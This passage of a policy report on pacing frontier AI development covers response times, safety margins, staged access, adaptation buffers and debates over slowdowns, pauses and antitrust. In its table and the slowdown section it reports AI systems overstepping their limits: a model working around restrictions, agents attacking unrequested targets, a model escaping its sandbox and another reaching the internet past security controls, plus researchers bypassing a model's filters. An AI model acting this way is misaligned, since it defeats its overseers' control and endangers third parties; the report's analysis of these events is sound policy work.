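| OpenAI o1 | Scores rose with inference compute | OpenAI, in its own tests | Inside OpenAI, from 2023 | Inability arguments; training-compute thresholds | Thresholds still omit inference after almost 27 months | After |
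| DeepSeek-R1 | Open weights matched o1 at contest mathematics | The public, when DeepSeek published | Foreseeable in kind, not in date | Closed developers' filters and account bans | No recall possible | After |
| METR's time horizon | Agents outgrew the test | METR, as its error ranges widened | Yes, but replacement tasks came late | Measurement of capability | Over six months from warning to new results | After |
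| METR's study of Anthropic | Progress became about twice as fast | Anthropic and METR, from internal data | Partly | Anthropic's threshold for research speed | 20 days from declaring the threshold met to announcing a slowdown | After internal use |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Exploit writing jumped | Anthropic, in testing | No | Release decision; no hacking threshold existed | Six weeks from first internal use to restricted release | Before public access |
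| OpenAI's long-running model | The model worked around restrictions | Staff, during internal use | No, tests missed it | Controls that check one action at a time | Dates not published | After internal use, before release |
| Responsible Scaling Policy | Biology tests stopped giving clear answers | Anthropic, testing Claude Opus 4 | Yes, in the 2023 plan | Capability thresholds; promise to pause | Filters ready at launch; rewrite nine months later | Filters before, rewrite after |
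| US model withdrawals | Researchers bypassed Fable 5's filters | Amazon researchers | Anthropic thought it difficult but possible | Filters; export controls | 3 days from release to withdrawal | After |

Cutting off access was the quickest response because it required only a decision. The Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter, and the company disabled two models the same day. METR's response took longer because it had to design new tasks and time people on them. But a company can withdraw a model only if somebody is already using it, so most of the quick responses came after some exposure. Mythos Preview was an exception in that the public had not been exposed to it, though Anthropic's staff had used it for six weeks.

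The right response also depends on the danger. Software companies can repair flaws, so defenders benefit from early access to a model that finds them. Biological threats have no equivalent of a quick patch, but an attacker needs materials and laboratory skill, so governments can intervene at those points. An agent can exceed its permissions without an outside attacker, so the developer has to monitor and limit its own use of the agent. Faster research may do no direct harm, but it leaves less time to prepare for the other three dangers.

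### Growth during a delay

If the leading time horizon doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(L/d) during a delay of L months. The table compares the recent doubling time with METR's original estimate.

| Delay | Growth if d = 3.6 months | Growth if d = 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 30-day review | 1.2 times | 1.1 times |
| Six-month study | 3.2 times | 1.8 times |
| One-year law | 10 times | 3.3 times |

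If a planner wants a response to take effect before the horizon grows by more than half, they have about two months at the recent pace and four at the older one. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. The June withdrawals were much faster because officials used powers they already had.

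Growth in the time horizon does not by itself measure growth in risk, because risk also depends on who can use the model, what they want to do and what protections they face.

Even the chance of completing one particular attack need not grow in proportion to a model's time horizon. An attack like the one on AISI's simulated network would take an expert 20 hours. If success followed METR's curve with the earlier example's b of 0.6, a model with a two-hour horizon would complete such an attack 12% of the time, one with a 20-hour horizon 50%, and one with a 200-hour horizon 88%. The first tenfold increase in horizon would multiply the chance of success by about four, and the second by less than two.

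Risk can also rise without any growth in capability. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, anyone could run the model outside the company's service, although the model had not improved. Conversely, a good safeguard can reduce the danger from a model that is becoming more capable.

### Starting below the threshold

A safety margin leaves time for delay by requiring the developer to act before a model reaches the dangerous level. Suppose a plan requires new safeguards at a 40-hour horizon, and the developer needs six months to build them. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, the developer must start when the leading horizon is about 13 hours, but if it doubles every seven months, the developer can wait until 22 hours. The reanalysis of METR's human times suggests that the measured horizon could also be too low by a factor of 2.3. To allow for that error at the faster pace,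 the developer should start when the measured horizon is about five and a half hours.

The drawback of this approach is that the company must add protections early and may restrict harmless models. It also needs a way to measure how close a model is to a dangerous capability. Anthropic dropped its original margin because it lacked such a measure. Google's alert threshold worked better, prompting the company to add safeguards to Gemini 2.5 Deep Think.

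A sudden jump in capability can use up a margin at once. Mythos Preview was an estimated seven months ahead of the trend in hacking, which is more than a margin based on six months of ordinary progress would cover.

### Acting when the evidence is incomplete

Testers sometimes can't tell which side of a threshold a model is on. The International AI Safety Report calls the wider problem an "evidence dilemma", because AI improves quickly while evidence about its risks emerges slowly. Governments may choose a useless rule if they act early, or act too late if they wait for conclusive evidence. Nations at the 2023 AI safety summit in Bletchley, England, commissioned the report series. More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition, and 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated an adviser, according to Bengio and colleagues.

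Developers faced the same choice over biological weapons in 2025, when Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all added safeguards as a precaution.

A simple calculation shows why precaution can make sense. If there is a 10% chance that a model would really help people make biological weapons, and a filter would prevent 80% of the resulting harm, the filter is worth using if its drawbacks amount to less than 8% of that harm. For an attack that could kill thousands, most filters would be worth using. The later trial with 153 novices was too small to change this conclusion much.

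The case for precaution is weaker in hacking, where filters also block harmless programming work, as Fable 5's new classifier did. Precaution is also difficult to end, since a company may never be able to rule out danger. The company therefore needs to say what evidence would let it relax a safeguard, or keep the disruption small enough to leave the safeguard in place.

### Staged access and regular reports

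Staged access lets a developer find problems while only a small group of users has the model, and it gives defenders a head start. It works best if each stage has a purpose and a condition for ending it. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #77* that the limited release of GPT-5.6 allowed for capability assessments.

The disadvantages fall on those outside the early group, and most organisations were outside it with Project Glasswing. The reason for excluding them also weakens once attackers can download a comparable open model, probably within several months. The first stage has risks too. For example, OpenAI's long-running model had effects outside the company while only a limited group of staff could use it.

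Regular reports can cover models that a company uses internally and has no plans to release. But if the company reports every six months, its latest report will be three months old on average. Even the updates to the International AI Safety Report age quickly. According to Transformer, the first update, in late 2025, put the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, at about 25%. Anthropic reports in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools about a year later.

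Anthropic's requirement to report within 30 days on a significantly riskier internal model helps with this. Amodei would go further and require a new risk assessment whenever a company starts to train or internally deploy a new frontier model, rather than on a fixed schedule.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) also proposes embedded evaluators, outsiders with ongoing access similar to an employee's. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments and would examine training as well as finished models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to the idea in September and has begun to work with such evaluators. The evaluators can notice a change between reports, but the public will not learn of it if the company redacts their findings as heavily as Anthropic redacted METR's.

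### Strengthening defences before a capability spreads

A developer's safeguards matter less once other companies can reproduce its model's abilities. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner distinguishes between building the strongest model at a given time and reaching a fixed level of ability. Training the strongest model keeps getting more expensive, so governments can watch a few large computing clusters. But the cost of reaching any fixed level, such as the ability to help a novice attack a power grid, falls rapidly after the first model reaches it.

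Toner compares restricting AI to restricting nuclear weapons in a world where they need less and less uranium. At first, inspectors could watch a few large facilities. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with enough land, because soil contains traces of uranium. She thinks trying to keep a fixed AI capability away from everyone indefinitely would become similarly invasive and still fail.

The cost of using AI also falls. Mythos Preview's attack on the HAWK signature scheme cost about $100,000. Epoch AI puts the fall in the price of a given benchmark score at 13-fold a year. If that rate applied to such work, the same attack would cost about $7,700 after one year and about $600 after two.

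Toner therefore recommends using what she calls an **adaptation buffer**, the time between a clear forecast of a dangerous capability and its spread to people who might misuse it. During this time, governments and companies could screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment, plan for recovery after an attack or help power and water suppliers improve their security. They can lengthen the buffer by delaying the capability's spread or by forecasting it earlier. When OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, Toner concluded that the buffer for biology had already begun.

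*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi et al., 2024) uses a wider framework for reducing the harm from a capability that has already spread to some extent. Society can avoid dangerous uses, defend against them or repair the damage. For example, prosecution might deter a cyberattack on a hospital, an updated network might block it, and backups would let staff restore patient records. Society then has to keep assessing new risks, choosing responses and carrying them out. Bernardi and colleagues call the capacity to do this resilience.

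Resilience is hard to plan for without a way to measure it. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) recommends starting with the outcome that matters, such as how well a society copes with a particular shock, and then identifying and measuring the capacities that affect it. For cyberattacks, a government might record how many hospitals install an urgent update within two weeks, which is a much better indicator of whether hospitals are safer than the number of flaws AI has found.

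Project Glasswing was a good test of the idea, and repairs to open-source software lagged behind the discovery of flaws. Funding for maintainers and quicker ways to install updates might have improved security more than another search for flaws.

A harder test began on 2 December 2026, when the US government said that AI companies had made discoveries affecting the security of some cryptographic systems in current use (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #87*). The National Security Agency advised an immediate move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. Unlike HAWK, the affected systems are already in use, so many organisations could still be exposed when other models find the same weaknesses.

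Toner acknowledges that the strategy could fail if the buffer is too short, several threats arrive together, or a new technique suddenly improves models people have already downloaded. She is much less confident that adaptation would work against AI systems that escape human control, because people have no experience of adapting to machines more capable than themselves.

### AI as normal technology

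The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are more optimistic about adaptation. They argue that AI is a "normal technology" whose economic effects depend on slow human processes. Companies must turn a new ability into products, reorganise work around it and satisfy regulators. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they compare this view with the scenario *AI 2027*, in which change is much faster.

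The argument is strongest for employment and everyday business, and it is consistent with the evidence that agents perform worse on real work than on benchmarks. But slow adoption by companies does not slow down an attacker, as Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) themselves say in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention*. Their separate argument about misuse is that society can prepare for attacks without strict controls on what AI companies release.

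Kapoor and Narayanan use automated tools for finding software flaws as their main precedent. These tools have been far better than unaided people for years, and anyone could download them, yet defenders used them well and software became safer. By contrast, restrictions on encryption in the 1990s limited a technology that now protects online banking and shopping. They also warn that controls on AI would tend to expand. If open models are only months behind, a government determined to stop the spread of AI capabilities would soon have to restrict open weights and approve each new release.

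Kapoor and Narayanan judge how extraordinary an intervention is by whether it acts on anticipated harm, restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking. The US withdrawals in June met all three criteria to a large degree. Testing models before release through voluntary agreements is much milder, and Kapoor and Narayanan accept that it could give defenders useful time.

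The precedent is limited in an important way, because the earlier automated tools mainly helped people find flaws, whereas Mythos Preview's clearest advance was in turning flaws into working attacks. Kapoor and Narayanan do not expect a painless transition, and they say that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk. They concede that the American government has a poor record on this kind of preparation, which requires new funding and cooperation among many agencies, but they argue that it should get better at ordinary policymaking. That is good advice, but it may not produce results within the few months of delay that restrictions can provide.

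### Slowing down

Slowing development gives every other measure more time. Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because researchers could learn little about the dangers of capable agents from models that weak. He compares studying those dangers in such models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can study, and he believes another year or two of alignment work before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk.

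Amodei gives two reasons for urgency. AI has begun to speed up its own development, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face pursued their goal as a group, against targets nobody had asked them to attack. In September, he worried that within 6 to 12 months a similarly misaligned but more capable group of agents could build a lasting network of hijacked computers across the internet. This forecast covers one path to harm, and he gave no probability for it.

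The two leading American companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, have both slowed some of their work. OpenAI paused work in August after an unreleased model escaped from its sandbox (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). Anthropic announced a delay in September after an internal model got around security controls and reached the internet without permission (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company moved dozens of technical staff from its core capability teams to safety and security, and that more than 100 others will follow. Anthropic will extend its six-week delay to pretraining if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

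The choice of what to delay matters a good deal. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), the AI Futures Project estimates how much time several measures would gain. It considers when AI could fully automate AI research and when it could automate nearly all white-collar work.

| Measure | Delay to automated AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
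|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait before using each new model for research | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait, starting in January 2027 | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |

Delaying pretraining once by six weeks while other research continues pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. A waiting period works better because it slows each round of improvement. The estimates have wide ranges and assume that developers keep to the waiting period for every improvement, including small ones, but Anthropic's 14-day wait is only an experiment.

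Amodei wants Congress to require an initial waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend. Lifland supports this but is less enthusiastic about blocking models that reach a capability threshold without better safety, because officials would have to make disputed judgements about risk. The AI Futures Project prefers a cap on the compute that companies use for AI research. A cap is easier to define, but like the laws' training thresholds, it would need to change as algorithms become more efficient.

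### The case for a pause

Lifland doubts that slowing development by months is enough. He thinks it will take many years to learn how to build superintelligent AI safely, and America's lead over China is much shorter than that. He therefore argues that the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it is serious about an international agreement. If China refuses, he thinks American companies should resume as slowly as they can without falling behind.

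Amodei objects that a pause could let authoritarian states build powerful AI first and would delay medical and other benefits. But he supports coordination with China and welcomes a new hotline between the two governments for reporting AI incidents. Much of the disagreement depends on how long the safety work will take, because a domestic slowdown could provide an extra year, but an extra ten years would require China to slow down too.

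In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Amodei gives no argument for his claim that good choices can make the risks "very small". He adds that Anthropic's attempt to lead on both safety and capability encourages other companies to race on capability too. Anthropic's staff transfers and delays show that a leading company can give up some speed, but not that the time gained will be enough.

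Another question is who should decide. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but does not want the industry to regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when Amodei proposed a slowdown. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (2026) proposes shared safety standards and limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Such limits would require an agreed measure of the capability gap and outsiders who could check it.

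The proposal furthest from self-regulation is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. It has not become law. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. A ban on precursors could stop companies before they build something uncontrollable, but a broad list of traits could cover systems already in use, which is the objection in Reason's title. In November, Casar said that a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, was a priority for the next Congress.

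Without a law, companies that slow down together could face legal trouble under American antitrust law, which generally lets each company decide alone to make less of a product but may prohibit rivals from agreeing to do so. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made such an agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that safety work need not wait for one.

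Most of the antitrust experts who answered the US Chamber of Commerce for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance could clarify that companies may share information about dangerous behaviour or develop common tests. Guidance would be less useful for agreements to delay products, which directly limit what customers can buy. A speed limit set by law would avoid much of this problem, because companies would be obeying a rule instead of agreeing on one among themselves.
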